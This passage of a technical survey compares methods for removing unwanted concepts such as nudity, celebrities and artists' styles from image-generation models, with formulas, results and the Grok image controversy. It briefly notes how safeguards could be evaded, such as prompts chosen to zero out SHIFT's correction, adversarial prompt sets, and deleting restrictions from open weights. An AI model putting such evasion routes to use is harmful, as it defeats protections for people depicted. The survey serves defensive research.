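Suppose the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the only retained concept has direction (1, 0). The overlap is 0.36, so RASteer removes 64 percent of the shared part, and d becomes about (0.26, 0.97) after scaling to unit length. An activation of (5, 0) belongs purely to the retained concept. With β = 2, CASteer would turn it into (1.4, −4.8), which hardly resembles the original, while RASteer would turn it into about (4.3, −2.5). Removing the shared part completely would leave the activation unchanged.

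Wu and colleagues don't completely remove the shared part because the unwanted concept may depend on those features too. In one of their examples, Snoopy remained recognisable when they removed all of the shared part.

When Wu and colleagues used RASteer to remove Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, recognition of Snoopy fell from 98.3 to 10.8 percent. Without the retain subspace it fell only to 25.4 percent, so making the direction more specific also improved removal. Mickey Mouse stayed recognisable in 99.6 percent of his pictures, compared with 94.6 percent under CASteer, and his pictures changed less (an FID of 82 against the originals, compared with 180). For nudity, they counted 612 exposed body parts without a restriction, 24 with CASteer and 13 with RASteer.

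The evidence for removing only part of the overlap is weaker. For Snoopy, full removal was about as effective (12.1 percent recognised). For Van Gogh, full removal was much more effective according to the classifier, with 11.2 percent recognised, against 32.9 percent after partial removal. Judging by CLIP similarity, however, full removal may have left more of the style.

The rule also gives the least protection to the concepts most closely related to the removed one, which are the most at risk. At an overlap of 0.9, RASteer removes only a tenth of the shared part, so it behaves almost like CASteer.

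For characters and artists, Wu and colleagues measured damage on the same concepts that were on their retain list, so the results are weak evidence about unlisted neighbours. The nudity test is more informative because its list contained only "person", "dog", "car", "pizza", "train" and "bench". Pictures for ordinary captions still stayed closer to the originals than with CASteer. The average LPIPS, a measure of visible difference between two pictures, was 0.304, against 0.351 for CASteer.

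### Directions from sparse autoencoders

Prompt pairs yield one direction for one chosen concept. A sparse autoencoder can find thousands of directions before anyone decides what to remove. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active components. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, train one on activations x from a cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion:

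z = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder W turns x into a longer list of numbers z, called features. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder D rebuilds the activation as x̂, and training reduces the difference between x and x̂. Each column of D is a direction in the network's activations. Since only a few features are active at a time, many come to represent something recognisable, such as a cartoon style.

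To find the features for a concept, Cywiński and Deja compare activations from pictures with and without it. A feature's score is its share of total feature activity in pictures with the concept minus its share in pictures without it. Most features score near zero, and the method selects those that score above a threshold. During generation, it multiplies a selected feature by a negative number whenever the feature is more active than usual, then decodes the result and passes it to the rest of the network. As in CASteer, the correction reverses the concept and applies only where the concept seems to be present.

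Developers can see which parts of a picture activate a feature before they block it, which makes this approach easier to inspect than most. But the autoencoder must be trained separately, in this case on activations from 81,600 prompts covering 20 kinds of object and 50 styles. Gaintseva and colleagues also object that nobody can choose in advance which concepts will get a feature.

SAeUron's effectiveness against nudity is uncertain. On the I2P prompts, Gaintseva and colleagues report 18 exposed body parts with SAeUron, while Wu and colleagues report 372. Both use the same base model and report similar counts for the unrestricted model. A gap this large probably comes from a difference in setup, such as which features were blocked.

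### Steering models without separate cross-attention

It is not obvious where to apply CASteer's formula in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, because they have no separate cross-attention layers. However, FLUX.1 keeps text and picture tokens in separate streams in 19 of its blocks. SHIFT, a method by Konovalova and colleagues, steers the text stream at the end of each of these blocks.

Each block adds an update to the text vectors it receives. Correcting only the update would leave behind whatever the incoming vectors already contained, so SHIFT corrects the sum. The directions come from pairs such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity", with a separate direction for each block and token position. SHIFT subtracts them with a strength of

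γ · c · p / (1 − p)

and then restores each vector to its former length. Here γ is a constant, and c is the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of the prompt and of the concept's name, limited to between 0 and 0.15. A simple classifier estimates from the current activations the probability p that the concept is present. The ratio p / (1 − p), which SHIFT caps at 20, is the odds, as in Dynamic Negative Guidance. In SHIFT it is a practical choice without a derivation, but the classifier has the advantage of supplying p immediately.

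This makes SHIFT suitable for fast models. On FLUX.1-schnell, which uses four steps, SHIFT reduced the number of exposed body parts for the I2P prompts from 612 to 105, while the best weight-editing method reduced it to 342. Correcting only the first two steps was enough to remove Snoopy, while correcting only the last two had almost no effect. A single direction computed at the first step worked as well as a separate direction for each step.

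SHIFT reduced the count on FLUX.1-dev from 605 to 152, or to 156 with directions computed on the faster model. Both results are close to Differential Vector Erasure's 146. Preparing a concept for SHIFT takes about 8 to 16 minutes.

Konovalova and colleagues also checked whether SHIFT merely reacts to keywords. Only 72 of the 4,703 I2P prompts refer to nudity explicitly. SHIFT still reduced the count on FLUX.1-dev by 73 percent for the other prompts, compared with 90 percent for the explicit ones. It also suppressed Snoopy when the prompt asked for "Charlie Brown's dog" or "Schulz's beagle character".

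#### One direction for unsafe content?

SHIFT can remove all seven I2P categories at once by adding up their corrections, each with its own value of c. On FLUX.1-schnell, this reduced the share of inappropriate images from 40.6 to 14.0 percent. SHIFT's directions for six inappropriate categories are nearly parallel, with an average cosine of 0.89, which seems to conflict with the finding of Park and colleagues that unsafe categories have little more in common than unrelated harmless ones.

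Park and colleagues compared short phrases in a text encoder, whereas Konovalova and colleagues compared activations inside FLUX. Some of the similarity between SHIFT's directions may come from how the prompts were written. The prompts for every category use the same 135 descriptions of people, followed by a comma and a word such as "hate" or "violence". The comparison concepts were objects, and their prompts had a different form. Adding a harmless abstract word to the same 135 descriptions would show how much of the similarity has to do with harm.

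#### Weaknesses of SHIFT

Small details are hard to remove with SHIFT, the opposite of what Dong and colleagues found with ProtoRe. At the highest strength tested, people still wore glasses in 52 percent of the pictures, down from 93 percent, and the rest of each picture changed considerably.

The factor c is another possible weakness. If a prompt has no CLIP similarity to the word "nudity", c is zero and the correction inside the blocks stops. An attacker could search for prompts like this that still produce nudity. Konovalova and colleagues did not test attacks designed against their method.

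#### Steering towards a chosen substitute

Semantic Steering, the method of Li, Wang and colleagues, has no such factor to exploit. It also specifies what to draw instead of the unwanted concept. Its prompt pairs contrast that concept with a safe one, such as "a photo of Taylor Swift" and "a photo of a Caucasian woman", and adding the difference to the text vectors moves the picture towards the safe concept. It can also turn a request for Monet's style into pixel art or a realistic photograph.

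Li, Wang and colleagues added random noise to individual blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to find out where a concept is easiest to capture. Noise in an early block made the picture unrecognisable, and noise in a late block changed only fine details. Noise in a middle block mainly affected the subject, such as a celebrity's face. They therefore compute one direction in the tenth of 24 blocks, halfway through generation, using only the text tokens that differ between the two prompts.

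How well the direction removes a concept depends on which blocks it is added to. With no restriction, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.602 on a celebrity detector. Adding the direction to several middle blocks lowered the score only to 0.547, and adding it to several early blocks lowered it to 0.322 but distorted the pictures. Adding it to blocks 3 to 10 lowered the score to 0.020. Using a separate direction for each block did no better (0.029), so one direction is apparently enough.

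Semantic Steering also withstood existing attacks well. On FLUX.1-dev, it cut the NudeNet score for Ring-A-Bell prompts from 0.435 to 0.057, while ESD, the best of the other methods, cut it to 0.127. But these prompts were not designed to defeat Semantic Steering either.

Because the method doesn't check the prompt, it applies the same correction to every request, so even a prompt for a mountain lake gets the shift from Taylor Swift to an anonymous woman. The average harm on ordinary captions was modest. With celebrities removed from Stable Diffusion 3.5, FID rose from 17.85 to 18.34 and CLIP score fell from 0.329 to 0.305. But ordinary captions rarely ask for famous people, so these averages would hardly reflect damage to pictures of other singers.

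## Excluding what resembles a set of example images

A list of unwanted words doesn't help when neither the prompt nor anything obviously related to it is on the list. Kim and colleagues give the example of "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces an imitation of *The Scream*, although the prompt mentions neither the painting nor Edvard Munch. A provider could add "Munch" to the list, but only after finding out that this prompt produces an imitation of his work.

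Safe Denoiser uses example images to define what a model should not produce. Given four versions of *The Scream*, it steers generation away from whatever resembles them. In the sample pictures, this removes Munch's style but keeps Barbie. This approach should also help against adversarial prompts such as those in MMA-Diffusion, which lead to nudity without mentioning it.

### The theorem

Safe Denoiser aims to sample from a "safe distribution", the same target as ideal refusal. The ordinary estimate of the finished picture averages over all the clean pictures that could have produced xₜ. Sampling from the safe distribution requires the same average over safe pictures only.

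Let D be the ordinary average, S the average over safe pictures and U the average over unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues prove that

S = D + β\* · (D − U), with β\* = Zᵤ · pᵤ(xₜ) / (Zₛ · pₛ(xₜ))

Zᵤ and Zₛ are the overall shares of unsafe and safe pictures, and pᵤ(xₜ) and pₛ(xₜ) are the probability densities of xₜ when noise is added to an unsafe or a safe picture.

There is a short way to see why this holds. Let q be the probability that xₜ came from an unsafe picture. The ordinary average is then a mixture, D = (1 − q) · S + q · U, and solving for S gives

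S = D + [q / (1 − q)] · (D − U)

By Bayes' rule, q is proportional to Zᵤ · pᵤ(xₜ) and 1 − q to Zₛ · pₛ(xₜ), so β\* equals q / (1 − q), the odds that the picture is unsafe.

Dynamic Negative Guidance uses the same odds for text. The formula keeps its form when noise predictions replace the averages, because the weights 1 + β\* and −β\* sum to 1. If both methods use the same boundary and Dynamic Negative Guidance has an overall strength of 1, they have the same target distribution. However, Koulischer and colleagues get the unwanted prediction from a network and build up the odds over many steps, while Kim and colleagues compute both from distances to example pictures at the current step.

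Dynamic Negative Guidance needed extra training to obtain the prediction for the unwanted concept in its tests on digits and small photographs. A text-to-image model can make that prediction from a phrase, so Kim and colleagues' objection that the method needs extra training does not apply to such models.

### One step with two examples

Suppose again that a picture has only two values. Let √aₜ be 0.8 and √(1 − aₜ) be 0.6, and let the unfinished picture xₜ be (0.8, 0.4). The two unwanted examples are (1, 1) and (0, 0.5).

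Adding noise first shrinks a picture by the factor 0.8, so the comparison is with (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 0.4). Their squared distances from xₜ are 0.16 and 0.64. The closeness of each example is

exp(−squared distance / (2 · 0.36))

which gives 0.80 and 0.41. As shares of their total, these are 0.66 and 0.34, so the unsafe average U is 0.66 · (1, 1) + 0.34 · (0, 0.5), or about (0.66, 0.83).

If the network's ordinary estimate D is (0.5, 0.4), then D − U is (−0.16, −0.43). If the picture has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, the odds are 0.25 and the safe estimate is about (0.46, 0.29). At 50 percent, the odds are 1 and the safe estimate is (0.34, −0.03).

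In a two-dimensional test by Kim and colleagues, the exact weight kept samples out of the unsafe region while still covering the whole safe region. Halving the weight let some samples into the unsafe region, and doubling it kept samples out of both the unsafe region and the safe area around it.

### What the algorithm changes

The two examples don't determine the odds. That would also require knowing how many safe pictures could have produced xₜ, and the training set has billions of pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore replace the denominator with a tuned constant η and use

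weight = η · average closeness to the examples

In the example above, the average closeness is about 0.61. With η = 0.33, the value used when combining the method with SAFREE, the weight is 0.20. It would be the same whether the true odds that the picture is unsafe were 0.01, because many safe pictures are nearby, or 50, because hardly any are. Closeness can't exceed 1, so the weight can't exceed 0.33, but under the theorem it should be 9 when a picture has a 90 percent chance of being unsafe.

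The unsafe average is also an approximation, since it comes from a finite set of examples. An unwanted picture that looks like none of them gets almost no correction. In text-to-image tests, the method acts only during the early steps, from 1,000 down to 780, because a blend of example pictures disturbs fine detail later. It also sets any weight below a threshold to zero.

The theorem also doesn't cover the usual guidance towards the prompt, which the sampler adds after the correction has changed the unprompted estimate. Because of these gaps, the exact guarantee doesn't carry over to the algorithm, and the case for using the algorithm depends on tests.

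### Results of the Safe Denoiser

Kim and colleagues ran 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted a picture as unsafe if its NudeNet nudity score was above 0.6. They also tested SAFREE, which alters the encodings of suspicious words.

| | Without SAFREE | With SAFREE |
|---|---|---|
| Without Safe Denoiser | 96.2% | 60.1% |
| With Safe Denoiser | 63.3% | 46.9% |

The two methods are about equally effective alone and more effective together, though nearly half of these prompts still succeed when both are used. If the methods worked independently, about 40 percent would succeed, so they seem to stop some of the same attacks.

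The improvement was smaller across the seven I2P categories. On 10,000 prompts from another dataset, CoPro, the average probability of inappropriate content fell from 0.223 to 0.187 with Safe Denoiser alone. Adding it to SAFREE lowered the average from 0.153 to 0.144, but made illegal activity and shocking content slightly more likely. With 515 examples, Safe Denoiser added only 0.02 seconds to the 3.18 seconds it takes to generate a picture.

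Kim and colleagues also tried to remove Chihuahuas from a model that draws the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The original model produced a recognisable Chihuahua 68 percent of the time when asked for one, and the restricted model never did. But the appendix reports that accuracy on the other 999 classes fell from 76 to 14 percent, so by that measure the model also lost most of its ability to draw anything else. The main results suggest a more modest loss, with precision, a measure of picture quality, falling from 0.72 to 0.62. One likely reason for the drop in accuracy is that this version had no threshold for switching off the correction when a picture was already safe.

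A test with faces had the opposite problem. Women appeared in 64.0 percent of the model's pictures, and using 1,000 pictures of women as the unwanted set lowered this only to 55.6 percent. Kim and colleagues reasonably present the result as a reduction in bias, but ideal refusal with the same boundary would have left no women.

The evidence on memorisation comes from a single case. Stable Diffusion 1.4 can reproduce a training photograph of a real person almost exactly. When ten photographs of that person from the internet were used as examples of what to exclude, the model produced a new picture with similar hair and clothes.

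### Shielded Diffusion

*Shielded Diffusion* (Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) uses a fixed radius instead of a weight that fades with distance. Each protected picture has a "shield", a ball of radius r around it. If the current estimate of the finished picture falls inside a shield, the method moves it straight outwards to the edge. With r = 60, an estimate at a distance of 40 moves by 20, and one at a distance of 61 doesn't move. The method is also known as sparse repellency because it leaves the estimate unchanged most of the time.

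This gives a guarantee that is easier to check than Safe Denoiser's. If no shields overlap, the corrected estimate is always outside all of them. But the corrections from two overlapping shields cancel out if the estimate is exactly halfway between their centres.

An image outside all the shields can still show the unwanted concept. Kirchhof and colleagues measure distance in the latent space, where pictures with similar colours and composition are close together, so a nude in a new pose against a new background may be far from every example. The method is better suited to preventing copies, which is the use they tested at scale.

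One experiment used all 1.2 million ImageNet training pictures as shields and generated 50,000 new pictures. Without shields, 7.60 percent of the new pictures were within the radius of a training picture, and the examples shown are nearly copies. The most thorough search for nearby shields reduced this to 0.16 percent but increased the time per picture from 2.43 to 13.54 seconds. A quicker search took 4.63 seconds and left 1.08 percent. Precision hardly changed (0.792 to 0.768 with the thorough search), so the new pictures still looked like ImageNet pictures.

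Kim and colleagues found much more damage when they used Shielded Diffusion to remove Chihuahuas. Accuracy on the other 999 classes fell to 1 percent. They used a radius of 300, in a different model with a different scale of distances. A smaller radius might have spared more classes, but one large enough to cover a whole breed is likely to cover many other things.

### Safety-Guided Flow

Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, derive both kinds of push from one quantity, the maximum mean discrepancy. It measures how different two sets of points are, here the current picture and the unwanted examples. Moving in the direction that increases it fastest gives

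push = λ · (2/σ²) · average closeness · (x − weighted average of the examples)

where σ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance and λ is the strength. Apart from a scaling factor, this is Safe Denoiser's practical correction if x is the estimate of the finished picture. The link to Shielded Diffusion is looser. For a single example, a suitable σ makes the two pushes equally strong at one chosen distance, but they generally differ at others.

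The more useful contribution is Kim, Kim and Park's argument that a push should come early and then stop. Their proof assumes that, near the boundary between safe and unsafe pictures, the push points towards safety and the model's own movement across the boundary is small. Under these assumptions, early pushes carry more weight in a sufficient condition for safety. Stopping is harmless if the model, left alone, doesn't drift back into the unsafe region.

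They call the assumption about small movement strong, but defend it by arguing that a picture near the boundary is probably almost finished. This argument fits poorly with a recommendation to act at the start, when the picture is mostly noise.

The experiments are more convincing than the proof. Kim, Kim and Park applied a push of fixed length at different parts of the run, and also varied its length while keeping the total amount of push constant. The attack success rate was lowest when the push was confined to the first 20 or 40 percent of the run, and it rose when the push continued for longer at the same strength.

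Replacing Safe Denoiser with Safety-Guided Flow on top of SAFREE lowered the rate from 12.7 to 5.1 percent on Ring-A-Bell, from 20.7 to 16.4 percent on UnlearnDiffAtk and from 46.9 to 42.3 percent on MMA-Diffusion. The drop on Ring-A-Bell is the largest of the three, but it amounts to only about six images because there were just 79 prompts.

They also tested memorisation more systematically, using a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that they had trained to memorise a small set of pictures. They used these pictures as the unwanted set and looked at the 5 percent of outputs most similar to them. The lowest similarity score in this group fell from 0.437 to 0.328. FID improved from 41.19 to 32.44 when the push stopped early, but worsened to 43.07 when it continued throughout.

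Stopping the push early causes problems in models that use only a few steps. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) points out that the first 20 percent of a four-step run contains no step at which the method could act. On one four-step model, the push had to cover the whole run to have a noticeable effect.

### Example-Based Spatial Guidance

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, use example images only to find where the unwanted concept appears in the image being generated, and use text to steer the generation.

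They divide each concept into families. Violence, for instance, includes blood, weapon threats and physical combat. Each family has unsafe phrases, safe counterparts and a few example pictures. Generation then goes through three stages:

- The method compares the direction in which the prompt pushes the noise prediction with the direction for the whole concept. Once the two are similar enough, the correction switches on and stays on.
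- Attention maps show where the picture matches each family's phrases or its example pictures. Each location goes to the family that matches best.
- At each location, the method adds the prediction for that family's safe phrase and subtracts the one for its unsafe phrase, in proportion to the strength of the match.

Kil and colleagues compared this method with the earlier ones on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A vision-language model labelled each picture as safe, partly safe, fully unsafe or irrelevant to the prompt's subject. The table gives the share of pictures labelled safe or partly safe. The last row covers 60 prompts from each I2P category.

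| Prompts | SAFREE | SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | Example-Based Spatial Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.5% | 81.0% | 84.8% | 96.2% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 87.3% | 90.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 75.4% | 73.5% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| P4D | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| I2P, average | 54.5% | 57.6% | 49.5% | 73.6% |

In this comparison, adding Safe Denoiser or Safety-Guided Flow to SAFREE makes little difference and sometimes makes the results worse. On Stable Diffusion 3, both additions lowered the I2P average. This check is important because the larger gains were reported by the groups that developed the two methods. It isn't an exact replication, though, because Kil and colleagues used a different sampler and judge. They also had a competing method to promote.

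The method's lead is large, but the researchers tuned its settings separately for each concept, and their judge's ratings matched those of human raters on 82.6 percent of pictures. The method is also slow, taking 14.0 seconds per picture compared with 2.63 for the unrestricted model. Using 10 steps instead of 50 cuts the time to 2.79 seconds but also lowers the I2P average to 60.2 percent, which is still higher than SAFREE's average at 50 steps.

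### The cost of keeping the pictures

Someone has to hold examples of the pictures the model should never produce. This is manageable for adult nudity, and Kim and colleagues generated their 515 examples with Stable Diffusion. But possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary developer can't lawfully collect them. And a person who wants to be left out of a model's pictures would have to let the provider keep photographs of them for as long as the restriction lasts.

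Kim and colleagues respond that other safeguards need such data too, and that the sets used to train filters can be reused. This saves the work of collecting pictures, but Safe Denoiser, Shielded Diffusion and Safety-Guided Flow need the examples every time they generate a picture, whereas the developer of a filter can train it once and distribute only the classifier. If the model is open, distributing the safeguard therefore means distributing the set. Storing latents instead of pictures offers little protection, because the model's decoder turns them back into pictures.

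Safe Denoiser worked better with larger sets of example images, which is a reason to keep more of them. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that access to many unsafe images may be unrealistic.

Example-Based Spatial Guidance needs much less. It computes CLIP vectors from the pictures once and stores their average for each family, so users don't have to keep the pictures. It can also work without any pictures, although its I2P average then falls from 73.6 to 65.0 percent, mostly because of lower results on violence, self-harm and hate. On sexual prompts it scored 98.3 percent either way, so examples may be unnecessary in the category where possessing them is most likely to be illegal.

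## Why a restriction without retraining is sought

Refusal at inference time often slows generation and lets some unwanted pictures through. The case for accepting these drawbacks has four premises:

1. Once a model exists, training it again on cleaned data costs too much.
2. What a model must leave out changes after release and differs between deployers.
3. Editing the weights harms other abilities and may require a separate copy of the model for each concept.
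4. A deployer can add, alter or withdraw an inference-time restriction at once.

Dong and colleagues use much of this argument to support ProtoRe. Its strength depends largely on whether the provider runs the model on its own servers or lets people download the weights.

### The cost of training again

Training a model on filtered data can be expensive. Stable Diffusion 2's developers used a classifier to leave sexually explicit pictures out of the training data. According to their model card, training took 200,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. At an assumed price of two dollars an hour, the computing alone would cost $400,000, and the resulting model still had biased associations with nudity.

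Retraining a model from scratch is too expensive to repeat whenever an artist asks to be left out. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that creators should be able to opt out at any time, and they call retraining for this purpose impractical. Their alternative, concept ablation, takes about five minutes per concept, but it changes the model's weights. The cost of training from scratch is therefore a reason to look for a cheaper method, but not specifically for one that leaves the weights unchanged.

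Inference-time restrictions can also take a lot of compute. Concept Removal Guidance adds 1.6 seconds to each picture on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On comparable processors, the extra time would reach 200,000 hours after 450 million pictures, which a large service could plausibly produce. Safe Denoiser adds 0.02 seconds per picture and would reach the same total after 36 billion. A company that regularly trains new versions could also filter the training data for the next one, and would then need a restriction only until that version is ready.

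Filtering also loses useful data. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025) argue in *Beyond Memorization* that discarding every picture with a protected feature weakens the model, because it also learns other things from those pictures. But they also show why leaving the data unfiltered is inadequate. Suppose a concept appears in 0.2 percent of the training pictures, and the model produces every kind of picture at a rate within 0.1 percentage points of its rate in the training data. Then the concept must appear in at least 0.1 percent of the model's pictures, and a batch of 1,000 has at least a 63 percent chance of containing it.

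Their solution is to keep the picture but block part of what the model learns from it. In their example, the model should learn "a panda doing Kung Fu" from a picture of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, without learning his appearance. Training normally changes the weights along a gradient g, which shows how to predict the noise better for that caption. Kothandaraman and Pytlarz compute a second gradient, f, for a caption that describes the protected features, such as Po's yellowish-brown shorts. They then remove the part of g that points along f:

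g′ = g − (⟨g, f⟩ / ‖f‖²) · f

If g is (3, 1) and f is (1, 0), g′ is (0, 1). The method rescales it to the length of g, which gives about (0, 3.16).

To a first approximation, this update doesn't make the model any better at drawing the protected features. But the method applies while a pretrained model is being trained on additional pictures, so it doesn't address what the model can already draw. Someone also has to describe the protected features before training, so the method doesn't help with a concept that becomes unwanted later.

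### Rules that change after release

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a recent case of restrictions that came after release. In late December 2025, the social network X added a button for editing posted pictures with Grok, including pictures of other people, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's finding under Canadian privacy law, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). X and xAI told the commissioner that they began investigating on December 28, after learning that people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent.

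On January 8, 2026, xAI blocked such requests to Grok's account on X and limited image generation through that account to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other versions of Grok on January 14. X announced the same day that it would also stop users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or similar clothing where this was illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

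Grok's image rules depended on the user's location and on who was in the picture. In a post reproduced by Popular AI (2026) in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow some nudity for imaginary adults but not for real ones, and that this would vary with regional law.

None of this shows which technique xAI used. The company told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada about classifiers and other filters on prompts and outputs, but it is unclear whether it also changed the model or how the model generates pictures. The case provides evidence about when restrictions become necessary, but little about which method works.

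The commissioner concluded in June 2026 that the safeguards had been insufficient and that the companies had broken the law. X said its measures had cut violations by about half, but the commissioner objected that it was unclear what total had been halved. The companies disagreed with the findings and described further safeguards, which the commissioner said had not been shown to work.

Virginia and Oregon make broader accusations in lawsuits filed on November 23, 2026. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to Grok. In the Oregon justice department's announcement, Duncan's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), the state's attorney general says that SpaceX, which now owns both companies, knowingly designed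 a product without necessary safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations. According to Popular AI, X's safety team replied that users had deliberately bypassed the protections and that the company had since tightened them.

An EU ban on AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), providers now need adequate technical safeguards to put systems that can generate such images on the EU market. A model released a year earlier has to meet a requirement that didn't apply when its developers trained it.

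Requirements change after release, but some late restrictions correct omissions that were foreseeable. The Grok case appears to be one example, since the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the companies could probably have prevented the harmful images by building robust safeguards before launch.

Selective refusal would also be only a partial answer here. It can keep nudity out of pictures, but a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, and a realistic picture of an imaginary person may look just like one of a real person. A service that edits photographs needs information from outside the picture to apply a rule that depends on either fact.

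### How weight editing works

Changing requirements would matter less if developers could edit the weights quickly and cleanly. Four methods come up repeatedly in comparisons with inference-time refusal.

**ESD** makes negative guidance permanent. A frozen copy of the original model supplies a target for the unwanted concept n:

target = ε(∅) − η · [ε(n) − ε(∅)]

Training then adjusts the edited model until its ordinary prediction for n matches this target. If ε(∅) is (0.4, 0.2), ε(n) is (0.6, 0.1) and η is 1, the target is (0.2, 0.3), which lies on the opposite side of the unprompted prediction from ε(n). After training, the network outputs the corrected prediction itself, so generation needs no subtraction. The ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes other parts of the network.

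**Concept ablation** replaces the unwanted concept with a broader anchor, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat, an internet celebrity. Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them, and inserted "Grumpy" into copies of the prompts. For each noisy picture xₜ, training reduces the difference

‖ε(xₜ, "a cute little cat") − ε(xₜ, "a cute little Grumpy Cat")‖

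while treating the prediction for "cat" as fixed, so that Grumpy Cat moves towards cats and not the other way round. An extra term keeps the model good at drawing ordinary cats.

The results also depend on which weights are changed. When Kumari and colleagues changed only the vector for the concept's name, a small spelling mistake in the prompt brought the concept back. Changing the cross-attention layers was more robust but did slightly more damage to similar concepts.

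**UCE** involves no training. In cross-attention, a matrix W turns each token's vector into a key or a value. UCE looks for a new matrix W′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖W′c − v‖² + Σ ‖W′k − Wk‖²

The first sum runs over the vectors c of unwanted concepts, each paired with a substitute output v. For "Van Gogh", v could be the old output for "painting". The second runs over the vectors k of concepts to keep. An equation gives the best W′ directly, so an edit is fast and can cover many concepts.

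**MACE** is also meant for long lists of concepts. It first solves a similar equation to remove the traces of the unwanted concept that the text encoder adds to the other words in a prompt. For each concept, it then trains a small add-on that weakens attention to the concept in the part of the picture where it appears. Finally, it solves another equation to merge the add-ons into a single set of weights.

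### Harm to other abilities

UCE's equation helps explain why removing a concept also harms related ones. Suppose the unwanted vector c and a related vector k both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8. The smallest edit to W that adds the required change d to the output for c also adds 0.8 · d to the output for k.

Adding k to the list of concepts to keep prevents this. The edit can then act only on the part of c that k doesn't share. That part has a length of 0.6, so the edit must be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as strong. Any unlisted concept that lies in that direction will change more than the unwanted one. A longer list protects more concepts, but it can increase the damage to those left off it.

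Training-based edits have a similar problem. Kumari and colleagues first trained the model to predict noise less accurately for pictures of the unwanted concept, but this also degraded similar concepts, so they turned to anchors.

*OPSD-Erase* (November 2026) identifies another source of error. During generation, an edited model works on its own unfinished pictures, but most editing methods train it on something else, such as noisy versions of the original model's pictures. Small errors can then add up until the edited model has to continue from unfinished pictures unlike any it saw in training.

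OPSD-Erase therefore lets the edited model generate from pure noise during training. At the unfinished pictures it reaches, the method compares its next step with that of a frozen copy of the original model:

- If the prompt asks for the unwanted concept, the frozen copy receives a safe prompt instead, and the edited model learns to take the same step.
- If the prompt is harmless, both models receive the same prompt, so the edited model learns to behave as it did before.

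*OPSD-Erase* reports that this method suppresses unsafe concepts more reliably than earlier edits while preserving ordinary pictures, both on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Z-Image, a newer flow-matching model. The method also remained effective when prompts were reworded, and when the developers removed several concepts together or one after another. The results come from the method's own developers, and the harmless prompts used in training may not protect every closely related concept. Even so, the results weaken the claim that editing the weights must do serious harm.

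One edited model can leave out several concepts, but deployers who want different combinations still need separate copies. Ten optional restrictions allow 1,024 combinations, and storing an edited model for each would be impractical. Small add-ons that a deployer can attach or detach reduce the storage needed, though they may interfere with each other when combined.

Refusal at inference time can also harm a model's other abilities, as it did with ProtoRe and Safe Denoiser. The advantage of leaving the weights unchanged is that the model regains those abilities when the restriction is removed.

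### Adding and withdrawing a restriction

Preparing an inference-time restriction isn't always faster than editing weights. SHIFT needs about 8 to 16 minutes per concept, compared with five for concept ablation, although the times come from different models. Several methods also need new settings for each concept or model, and finding them takes much longer than switching the restriction on.

Once restrictions exist, a provider can switch between them immediately. A single model in a server's memory can answer one request with nudity excluded and the next with Disney characters excluded. This suits a service with different rules for different countries or customers. If a restriction distorts harmless pictures, the provider can withdraw it without replacing the model.

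The speed of a response also depends on the provider, because a technique that works within seconds doesn't help during the days a company takes to decide on a restriction. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada criticised X and xAI for taking more than ten days to introduce technical measures after they started their crisis response. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 8, though the commissioner took no position on the exact number.

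A restriction that is easy to remove can also have a disadvantage. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. Someone in her position has little reason to value a restriction that the company can remove whenever it likes. A court order could make removal illegal, but outsiders would still have to check that the restriction stays on. The commissioner recommended annual audits by an independent third party, and the companies agreed to them.

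### The model still knows the concept

The strongest objection to inference-time refusal is that the model keeps the ability to generate the unwanted concept. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the restriction, often by changing a setting or deleting a few lines of code. They don't need to find a clever prompt or understand how the method works.

*OPSD-Erase* cites evidence that many people use open models to make explicit pictures. In a study of 40.6 million pictures from Civitai, a platform for such models, Wagner and Cetinić found that the share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024. The study doesn't show how many of these users removed a safeguard, but many would presumably remove one that blocked such pictures.

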